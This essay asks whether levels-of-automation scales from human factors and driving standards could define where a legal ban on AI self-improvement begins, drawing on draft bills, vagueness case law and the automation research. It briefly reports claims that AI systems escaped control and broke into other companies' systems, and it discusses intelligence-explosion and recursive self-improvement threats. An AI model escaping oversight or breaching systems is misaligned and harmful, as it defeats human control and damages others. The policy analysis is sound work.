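# Levels of automation as a legal test for AI research: can human-factors scales mark where a ban begins?

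## What is a level of automation, and why would a ban on AI self-improvement need one?

A level of automation is a grade on an ordered or labelled scale that describes how a person and a machine divide a task between them. Specialists in human factors, the branch of engineering that deals with how people work with machines, have drawn up such scales since the 1970s, first for undersea robots and later for aircraft and cars. Google DeepMind added one for AI systems in 2023. The scales were meant as aids to design and research, but they are now an obvious candidate for a legal test as well. Several proposals would limit or forbid AI that improves AI, and such a rule has to distinguish the automation it prohibits from the machine help that researchers may still use.

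A scale of automation gives a name or number to how much of a job people still do themselves. Home heating is a simple example. With a wood stove, somebody notices the cold and adds a log. A thermostat measures the room's temperature and switches the boiler on or off to keep it at the level the occupant has chosen, with nobody attending to it. A programmable thermostat also changes that setting by the clock. A "learning" thermostat works out the setting from the occupant's past adjustments, and the occupant only needs to overrule it now and then.

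An airline pilot with the autopilot engaged is in a similar position, with more at stake. The pilot enters a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot keeps making small adjustments to the control surfaces to hold them. The pilot watches the instruments, changes the targets when a controller asks, and disconnects the autopilot if something looks wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer runs the control loop from moment to moment. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and William Ferrell developed the idea in the 1960s for robot arms that people on Earth might one day operate on the Moon. Radio signals take about two and a half seconds to make the round trip, so an operator steering by hand would have to move, wait, look and move again. A better method was to send a short instruction and let a computer beside the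 arm carry it out. Sheridan later listed the supervisor's duties as planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result.

Even a familiar system like an autopilot takes some care to grade. Holding altitude is fully automatic, but the flight as a whole is not, since people still choose the destination and the way around a storm. The pilot's share of the work can also shrink with no change to the equipment. The autopilot can be in the same mode whether the captain is cross-checking every altitude change or has fallen asleep.

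### The work a ban would have to divide

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI models, from choosing questions and writing code to training, evaluation and release decisions. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks under six kinds of work: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Deciding includes direction-setting, which means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Designing means turning a question into an experiment that could answer it. Building covers code, datasets and the simulated environments in which models practise. Running means watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. Analysing means interpreting results, and communicating means writing memos and papers to share them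 with colleagues.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It uses a coarser division, in which research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and ration computing power, while research engineers write and debug code and keep the experiments running.

AI systems already contribute to much of this. One machine learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. Companies also use language models at very large scale to judge other models' outputs, including to filter training data. A year later,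 Rep. George Whitesides's office said in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the largest laboratories were increasingly using their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research.

A law against all such help would therefore immediately put most AI laboratories in breach, along with any graduate student who asked a chatbot to find a bug. The help it banned might also be of little significance. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see AI tools in human-driven research as no more remarkable than the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets.

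Drafters could instead ban only full automation, in which AI systems drive the whole process, but that ban could take effect too late. Toner and colleagues identify two dangers in automated AI research: people understand and control less of it, and they have less time to react to its results. Both dangers grow with the degree of automation and arise before it is complete. The scenario that worries safety researchers most, a self-reinforcing run of improvement often called an intelligence explosion, could start as machines take on a steadily rising share of tasks. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that such an explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be speeding the work up considerably. It could also begin out of public view, since companies often use new models internally before they release them.

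The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely any of this is. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will resolve the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Still, if there is even a moderate chance that the pessimists are right, both extremes make poor law. A rule in between needs a way to state how much automation is too much.

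### What the existing proposals measure

In March 2024 scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories of their statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. One red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that can replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". If a manager approves an overnight run in which a system upgrades itself and then goes home, the manager has approved the run but not assisted it, so on a literal reading it crosses the line. The signatories did not specify how much assistance would be enough. The red line also covers the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities",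 which leading AI companies aim to build. The signatories acknowledged that methods for implementing the red lines still needed to be developed.

The same question of degree arises in American legislation. In August 2026 Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It followed "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill forbids no research. Its only prohibition would bar the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology from agreeing to test a company's frontier model before release unless the company promised to disclose, on request, how much of the development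 work AI had done. The bill's examples of such information include an estimate of AI use "without human review", but it does not define human review. A developer that signs no testing agreement would have no obligations to the government under the bill.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much harsher and takes a different approach. It would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justified the bill by citing recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems. The bill targets a level of capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by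 Sanders and Casar from early September 2026, sets that level at systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the text introduced on 23 September as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only equals a competent professional falls under the earlier wording but not the later one. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

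The Sanders–Casar bill addresses self-improvement indirectly. Its "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include a system's capacity to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That too is something a system can do whether or not anyone lets it. A British private member's bill, which the law firm Pinsent Masons considers unlikely to pass, likewise defines its target by what a system can do to human authorities. The American bill also faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

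A capability test and an automation test catch different conduct. Suppose one laboratory runs a middling model in a closed loop, where experiments are proposed, run, judged and revised without a human step. Another laboratory has a far stronger model, and its staff check every step the model takes. A capability limit might stop the second laboratory and leave the first alone, but some proposals target the first laboratory's kind of conduct. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, for example, suggests that the United States open China's access to computer chips in return for a Chinese ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and develop their own successors. Whether that is happening depends on who does the work, so a ban has to address how people and AI systems divide it.

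### Fair notice

The Sanders–Casar bill would send individuals to prison for up to 20 years and impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies. A law with penalties this severe is subject to the long-standing vagueness doctrine. Under the due process clauses of the US Constitution, courts will not enforce a criminal law that fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or that is loose enough to invite arbitrary enforcement.

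*Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) dealt with a problem close to that of grading automation. Oklahoma had made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the current daily wage in the locality. Wages for the same work varied, so no single figure was the current one, and nobody could tell how far a locality extended. The Supreme Court struck the law down because people of ordinary intelligence would have to "guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the problem was enforcement. California required people stopped by the police to produce "credible and reliable" identification, but the law set no standard for what counted, so each officer could invent one. A statute that required only "adequate" human review of AI research would give inspectors much the same freedom.

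None of this rules out tests of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law, and Justice Holmes observed that people's liberty often depends on judging some matter of degree correctly. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a sentencing provision that made judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate its riskiness, but it did not object to standards such as "substantial risk" when juries apply them to what a defendant actually did. On that reasoning, a statute that grades a laboratory's actual conduct is easier to defend than one that grades what a typical project of its type would involve. American courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses, carry only civil penalties, or punish only knowing violations.

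European law has a similar requirement, the principle of legality, in Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The law must define an offence clearly enough for people to foresee the consequences of their acts. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager who had sold products such as vitamin C that counted as medicines under a broad French definition. The court reasoned that someone in business can take legal advice about a borderline product. A European court would probably expect AI companies, which have plenty of lawyers, to take legal advice too.

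So a ban built on levels might survive in court even if it were fairly vague, but it might not work. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, from 2025, argues that courts can tolerate ambiguity in ordinary crimes because mistakes there do not end civilisations. Judges clarify a statute by deciding cases, which come after the conduct. A ban meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be clear before anyone breaks it, so it must be clearer than the constitution requires.

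### What a prohibition needs from a scale

Together, the legal rule and the purpose of a ban require a classification test that defines the unit to be rated, produces agreement between raters, sets a threshold that tracks the harm, relies on facts an outsider can check, and resists relabelling.

Oklahoma failed to define its unit, the "locality". A ban on AI self-improvement would also need to define a unit, which could be a single task, a project, a line of research (a connected series of tasks pursuing one question or improvement), or a whole company. That choice alone can decide whether someone has broken the law. If the law applies the scale to single tasks, an automatic bug fix counts as fully automated AI research, and the engineer who started it is an offender. If it applies the scale to whole companies, a few executives who approve budgets can keep the rating low, however little anyone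 else does. Epoch AI faced the same problem when it made its list of tasks. The US occupational database O*NET, which describes about 1,000 jobs, has a computer scientist "analyze problems to develop solutions", which is far too broad to rate. Epoch AI split any task whose parts AI might plausibly automate at very different times, and it grants that other people could reasonably divide the work more finely or more coarsely. That flexibility is acceptable in a forecast, but a defendant would want the divisions fixed in advance.

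Rater agreement, meaning how often independent raters give the same case the same level, makes the *Connally* test measurable. Suppose an engineer asks a model to make training faster. The model writes and tests forty variants, and the engineer reads a one-page summary and adopts the best. One inspector will focus on the human decision at the end, while another will focus on the forty experiments that no person designed and the code that no person read. Epoch AI rated each of its tasks from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it, and called the result "quite subjective". Toner and colleagues decline to separate cleanly the cases where AI assists researchers from those where it replaces them, sensibly, because real workflows mix the two, but a prosecutor would have to separate them.

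A scale can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. For years, programs have tuned the settings of machine learning models in an unattended closed loop, trying combinations, scoring them and trying again, and this is among the more mundane parts of the field. If an AI system set the direction of research while people still typed much of the code, the work would rank lower on many measures of automation, but the loss of control would be larger if Toner and colleagues are right about where the danger lies. The threshold has to sit where people's understanding or time to react actually declines, even if that is harder to measure. Epoch AI warns that forecasts of automated research already rely on whatever is easy to count, such as computing power or benchmark scores, and legislators looking for a clear line will be tempted to do the same.

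An outsider also has to be able to establish the facts. According to Toner and colleagues, what the public knows about automation inside AI companies comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would improve on that by letting federal evaluators request a company's own metrics, its estimate of unreviewed work and the method behind the estimate. Numbers supplied by the company may be enough for monitoring, where an error reduces accuracy, but a criminal trial or a treaty between rivals needs evidence compiled by someone other than the accused party. According to the 2025 lawyer's essay, nuclear treaties worked because they banned concrete precursors. The share of research done without human review is much harder to inspect than a physical object such as a centrifuge.

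Companies would also have a strong reason to relabel their work to stay within the law. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even where the companies themselves dislike the consequences. The easiest response to a ban would be to change the description of the work and leave the work as it was. A company could appoint an employee to click "approve" on each experiment, split one automated project into twenty assisted ones, or call an autonomous researcher a coding tool. If the law counts approvals, the first of these would satisfy it, since an approval in a log is about the easiest fact for an outsider to verify and for a company to manufacture. A legislature could demand better evidence, such as the hours a reviewer spent or the proposals a reviewer turned down, but then inspectors would have to judge how much review is enough, and they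 would disagree again.

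## How do the Sheridan–Verplank and stage-model scales work, and how sound are they?

The best-known scale of automation comes from a 1978 report on underwater robots, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. It reviewed how people operate unmanned submersibles from a distance and how the operator's job changes as a computer does more of it. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and arms that a person controls remotely. The US Navy, which funded the work at MIT, wanted better teleoperators because divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and crewed submersibles were expensive, since they needed a pressure hull and life support.

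Robots needed neither, but they were hard to steer. Radio does not carry far through seawater, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels about 1.5 kilometres per second. At three kilometres the round-trip delay is about four seconds, longer than for a robot on the Moon, and the returning images are slow and coarse. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank laid a computer's prediction of the vehicle's movement over the delayed video or sonar image. In simulations, this let people keep good control in conditions that otherwise made it practically impossible.

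The other remedy was supervisory control, the method Sheridan had helped devise for the Moon. T. L. Brooks, a thesis student in the same laboratory, built such a system for a mechanical arm. To get a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut once, recorded the position and entered a short program. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If it met resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. When the nut came free, the arm stopped and control returned to the operator, who could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Because the operator chose the job and the computer determined how many turns it took, neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes the arrangement well. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels to cover the range between them.

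### Ten levels for one decision

The levels apply to a single elementary decision, such as whether to give the nut another turn. In paraphrase, they run as follows.

| Level | How the person and the computer divide the decision | What changes at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person works out what to do, and the computer at most carries it out | The person holds all the authority |
| 2 | The computer helps by listing options | The computer generates options |
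| 3 | The computer also recommends one, which the person may ignore | The computer gives advice |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to take it | The computer selects |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer acts, with permission |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | Approval becomes a veto |
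| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must then report what it did | The person loses the veto |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The person has to ask |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program finds that the person should know | The computer controls the reporting |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all | The computer takes the initiative |

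The steps between levels change different things. Levels 2 to 4 give the computer the search for options and then the choice among them. At level 5 the computer also carries out the action, but only if the person agrees. At level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. Levels 5 and 6 can look alike to an observer, because in both cases a person sees a proposed action and can stop it. But if the supervisor falls asleep, a level 5 system halts, while a level 6 system carries on. From level 7 to level 9 the power to act stays with the computer, and only the person's chance of finding out about the action shrinks.

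The scale also leaves out a good deal. A system is at level 5 whether it makes one proposal a day or one every second, and whether the person approving them is an expert with all the data or a trainee with a single button.

The scale also exists in several versions, which complicates citing it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. A system that recommends a single action is therefore at level 4 on this list but level 3 on the 1978 one. The time a person has to veto an action also changed, from plenty in the 1978 version to a restricted time in the 2000 version. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for oil and gas engineers, prints a revised scale with eight levels. Its level 8 is full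 autonomy, whereas a level 8 system on the ten-level scales still has to tell a person what it did if asked. A law that referred to "level 8 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale" would therefore be ambiguous.

### Four stages and a profile

Most work involves more than one decision, and machines do much besides deciding, so Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages that roughly follow how a person handles information. The first is acquiring information, where a machine can help a little by pointing a sensor, or a lot by filtering out whatever it classes as unimportant. The second is analysing information, where a simple aid extends a trend line and a more advanced one merges many readings into a single assessment. The third is deciding what to do, and the ten levels fit this stage most naturally. The fourth is acting on the decision. For instance, a photocopier user can sort and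 staple the pages by hand or leave some or all of that to the machine.

Each stage gets its own level, so a system has a profile. An imaginary intensive care ward might have this one:

| Stage | The machines' part | The staff's part | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Monitors track heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, and sound alarms | Nurses check alarms against the patient | High |
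| Analysing information | Software plots trends and flags a possible infection | A doctor makes the diagnosis | Medium |
| Deciding | Software lists the standard treatments | A doctor picks the drug and dose | Low |
| Acting | A pump delivers the drug at the set rate | A nurse loads the pump and can stop it | High |

The stages can vary almost independently. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the doctor, or have a doctor diagnose and let software pick the treatment. Parasuraman and colleagues gave the example of THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles. It has fairly high levels of automation in the first three stages and a low one in the fourth, because a person has to carry out the launch. The hospital and THAAD are both partly automated, but it would be close to meaningless to call them equally automated.

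Parasuraman and colleagues also set out a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer first identifies the stages a machine could help with and picks a provisional level for each. The designer then asks whether that level would reduce people's workload or just replace one kind of work with another, whether they would still know what was going on, and whether they might trust the machine too much or lose skills they will need later. Only after adjusting the level in light of the answers does the designer consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. The cycle then repeats. In 1998 a US National Research Council panel led by Christopher Wickens had reached a similar conclusion about air traffic control, recommending that in risky situations a computer should do no more than suggest an action to the controller.

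All of this is advice for designers choosing among systems that do not exist yet. Parasuraman and colleagues offered a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, but they did not explain how an outsider should determine the level of a system already in use, or of an organisation's past conduct. If two designers disagree about whether a system is "medium" or "high", it matters little because both will go on to test a prototype, but in a prosecution the same disagreement could decide the verdict.

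### Does more automation leave people less able to cope?

Human-factors researchers have long studied the loss of understanding that worries critics of automated AI research. They call people "out of the loop" when they lose track of an automated process and then cope badly when the machine fails. Such people have lost situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. If levels of automation reliably predicted this loss, a legislature would have a principled place to begin a ban.

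Endsley and Kaber (1999) ran one of the early tests in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Their own ten-level scale divided four functions between person and computer: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people did simulated trials of a fast-changing control task at various levels, and the automation sometimes failed. In normal conditions, performance improved most when the computer did the implementing, but people recovered worst from failures when they had not been implementing the options themselves. Generating options jointly with the computer produced worse results than leaving it to either one alone. When the computer selected the option, people had less work and better situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly.

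These effects did not rise or fall steadily with the level of automation. A shared arrangement did worse than the levels on either side of it, and people were better informed when the machine made the choice, although that sounds like the greatest loss of control. One experiment with thirty subjects is slim evidence, but it shows that a person's understanding can rise with the level of automation.

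Fifteen years later, in 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means "degree of automation"), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, later summarised and defended it. Because the experiments used different tasks and scales, the team needed a common measure. They counted a system as more automated than another if it had a higher level at the same stage, gave help at a later stage, or both. One author ranked the conditions in each experiment this way, and two others checked the rankings.

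For each experiment the team then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for exactly reversed. Across 16 experiments, more automation went with better performance while everything worked, with an average tau of 0.51. In the nine experiments that also tested what happened when the automation broke down and people had to take over, more automation went with worse performance, with an average of −0.34. Situation awareness tended to fall as automation rose, at −0.29 over 11 experiments. Workload generally fell too, although it rose sharply in two of the 12 experiments that measured it. The researchers call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

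Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered and analysed information with automation that also selected actions. The benefit in routine work rose to 0.68, and the harm after a breakdown grew to −0.90. The team concluded that people who stop choosing actions are much less ready to take over. This is the most useful finding for a lawmaker because it would place the danger at a particular boundary, between the second stage and the third. It is a good hypothesis, but the evidence is thin so far. The −0.90 comes from the only two of the six experiments that tested people after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin research group.

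Another weakness is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology pointed this out in 2018 in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, and reported no consistent pattern in those four experiments. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no difference in two.

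*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant. The crews followed test procedures for a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction. The crews did not handle faults any worse, and their workload did not change as expected. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes other studies with similar results. In one, a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. Process experts searched the records for moments when the operators had lost track of what was happening and found 17 probable ones, but the expected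 decline in performance did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues had five objections to the crew study. The most damaging is that a valve in the plant stuck while the computerised procedures, which were supposed to be making the crews dependent, kept working and so should have helped them deal with it. The study also measured awareness by asking which plant readings were important, whereas the model is about whether operators know the current values. It included no measure of routine performance for comparison, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. Finally, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased, as the model predicts.

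In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept to their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues are right that the crew study never took the automation away, so it cannot show that experts cope well without it. They also concede that the meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators in complex settings, and call the question open. The trade-off is therefore well supported for students doing laboratory tasks they learned in a few hours, but nobody has established that it holds for experienced professionals, the people a law on research laboratories would mostly concern.

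### The case against levels, and the replies

Some critics think the idea of levels is itself the problem and would not expect better experiments to help. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought that debates about definitions were wasting time, and that levels directed attention to the machine when success depended on how the machine and operator worked together. A single drone may also run several functions at different levels and change those levels during a mission. The board wanted planners to specify which decisions people would make and which the computer would make, in each phase of a mission and for each kind of user.

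Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods made a broader critique the next year in an article on "seven deadly myths" about autonomous systems. Two of the myths were that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels of autonomy give engineers a sound scientific basis for planning. The article distinguished two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A single scale cannot show the difference between them. A robot vacuum cleaner that chooses its own path but gets stuck under the sofa has plenty of self-directedness and little self-sufficiency, while the reverse is true of a highly capable machine that waits for orders.

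In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the dispute, which drew attention outside the field because car makers had adopted the driving levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* presented it as a sign that research was lagging behind the vehicles. David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment with Mica Endsley, opened the issue by acknowledging that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to repair the scales and keep using them. In a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019), he said the field needs descriptive accounts of how people respond at each level before it can build frameworks detailed enough for design. He used the SAE scale as an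 example of a scale that could be specified further.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. They cited the engineer Harold Price, who warned in 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines depended on large amounts of human performance data that did not exist and probably never would. They thought he had turned out to be right. They suspected the concept was faulty, in which case refining it would waste effort.

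In the same issue, Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed a replacement, in which designers analyse interdependence, or how people and machines rely on each other during a job. For each part of the work, the designer asks who could do it, who could help, and what each would need from the other. People need to be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. Two systems at the same level can differ completely in these respects. An autopilot that shows its current target and next turn is much easier to work with than one that only lights a lamp marked "engaged".

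Defenders of the scales kept the basic approach. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley held that the level of automation is still a key part of design, because designers must decide how much a system should do, whatever they call that decision. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she treats level as one choice alongside which functions to automate and when, and notes that the level for a task can shift over time. Sheridan also wrote in support of the approach, which he had started. He had long been modest about it, and in 2000 he compared the designer to a bridge builder who has to begin with subjective intuitions and turns to objective tools later.

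Both sides could be right, because a rough scale may help designers start a discussion even if it is useless for predicting how operators will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels offer an intuitive description of a difficult problem, but they argue that the description does not hold up once detailed engineering begins.

### Which objections affect a statute

Several of these criticisms matter much less for a legislature than for a designer, most clearly the criticism that levels predict poorly. An engineer who uses a level to forecast how a control room crew will react needs an accurate forecast. A legislature needs only a limit that is sensible on average, as a speed limit is, and evidence that higher levels bring more of the harm. That evidence is currently mixed.

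The distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness poses no problem for a drafter, since it matches the one between a capability test and an automation test. Because people and systems are interdependent, a system's level on a scale is weak evidence of whether people are really in control. An inspector could learn more by asking whether staff were able to see what a system was doing and redirect it, and could test the answers by watching them try.

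The scale's single dimension is a more serious difficulty, and the stage model solves it only for designers, who can work with a whole profile. A prohibition needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to turn the profile into a single answer, and the rule used in the 2014 meta-analysis cannot always do this. Suppose one system does all of the analysis itself and leaves the decisions to people, while another does a little of the analysis and a little of the deciding. The first has the higher level and the second reaches the later stage, and the meta-analysis gives no way to tell which is more automated. Its 18 experiments happened not to include such a pair. A legislature could avoid the comparison by regulating one stage, most plausibly decisions, given where the experiments found the sharpest change. But a fully automated analysis could then shape a decision that a person formally made.

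Practical experience with levels has also been discouraging. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer separately and in many combinations, which did not form a hierarchy. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could choose the combination that suited the situation. In the oil industry, the chief software architect of a group at the drilling company Schlumberger told a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers that a technical committee had been looking at levels for five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room had found them useful, and nobody said yes, though the society's PetroWiki still carries the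 scale.

Poor rater agreement would do more damage in court than at an airline, because an airline can drop a classification that does not fit, but a court has to apply the one in the statute. The closest thing to a test of agreement comes from a 1998 experiment in Norwegian simulators, for which two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning recount that years later they tried to confirm that sorting from the technical record. They knew which automatic devices had operated in each scenario, how many there were, how long they ran and how often the operators had taken over from them by hand. They tried one index after another, subtracting manual work from automatic work, counting events, adding up durations and treating each type of device separately.

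The indexes gave different results, and none of them reproduced the experts' sorting. A scenario could receive almost any classification, depending on the formula. This matters little to a designer, who can pick whichever measure suits the project and explain why. In court, the prosecution and the defence would each pick a formula, and both could defend their choice. The Norwegian researchers also had advantages an inspector would lack, since the scenarios were short, the plant was simulated and nobody involved had a reason to hide anything.

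## What do the driving levels and DeepMind's autonomy levels add?

The Norwegian researchers tried to work out a level from a record of what people and machines had done. On the scale that car makers use, the manufacturer instead assigns the level according to how it intends the system to work. SAE International first published this scale in 2014 as standard J3016 and released the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), in September. SAE took most of the scale from a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of automating vehicles, and added a level for full automation.

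### Four questions about a car

The previous edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, such as choosing when to overtake. Operational effort is making continual small corrections to steering, braking and acceleration. The dynamic driving task consists of the tactical and operational parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination.

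A system counts as driving automation only if it does some of this task continuously and responds to events as they happen. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with no other driver assistance is at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds its speed whatever the car in front does. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is at Level 1.

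SAE also defines a feature's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker means it to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on fixed roads and only in daylight. Fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave that domain. Either a person starts driving again, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop.

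Four questions then separate the levels. SAE lists five, because it splits the first into steering or speed alone and both together.

| Level (2021 name) | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who handles the fallback? | Where does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no driving automation) | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 (driver assistance) | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
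| 2 (partial) | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3 (conditional) | System | System | A person, who must be ready | Limited domain |
| 4 (high) | System | System | System | Limited domain |
| 5 (full) | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

At Level 2 the car can steer and keep its distance, but the driver must supervise it throughout. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must stay receptive, meaning able to notice an alert and take over. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without monitoring it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it alerts the person to take over. The person must also react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert sounds.

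Level 4 removes the duty of the person in the driver's seat to respond. If the motorway ends and that person is asleep, the car finds a safe way to stop. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in its domain, and even a Level 5 car may pull over in a white-out snowstorm, as a sensible driver would.

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels don't cover fallback or domain. Considering fallback helps anyone who worries about loss of control, since the harm in the 2014 meta-analysis appeared when automation broke down and people had to take over. When fallback counts, two systems that normally work equally well get different levels if one of them needs a person when something goes wrong.

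The 2026 edition rewords its introductory list of levels. Level 2, formerly "Partial Driving Automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed with continual supervision by the driver. SAE International warns that the phrases in this list are not the definitions, which come later in the document. A legislator who copied the list into a bill would enact a summary that SAE does not use for classification.

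### A label from the manufacturer

SAE also specifies what its levels apply to, as a ban on AI self-improvement would have to do. Each level applies to a feature while it is engaged, not to the car as a whole. One car might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, Level 3 driving in traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and the level that applies depends on which feature is on.

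In the 2021 edition, SAE International calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they sort features into kinds without ranking them. SAE does not regard Level 4 as better or more sophisticated than Level 2. A Level 3 feature that can handle open roads in bad weather is much harder to build than the Level 4 airport shuttles that have run on closed tracks for decades. SAE also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5, and no feature can have two levels at once.

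A law could still ban everything above a certain level, because the system's share of the driving never falls from one level to the next. SAE also groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving, since in all three the system does the entire dynamic driving task. A legislature could use that boundary without claiming that the numbers measure anything. It would go wrong only if it treated a higher number as proof of greater danger or skill.

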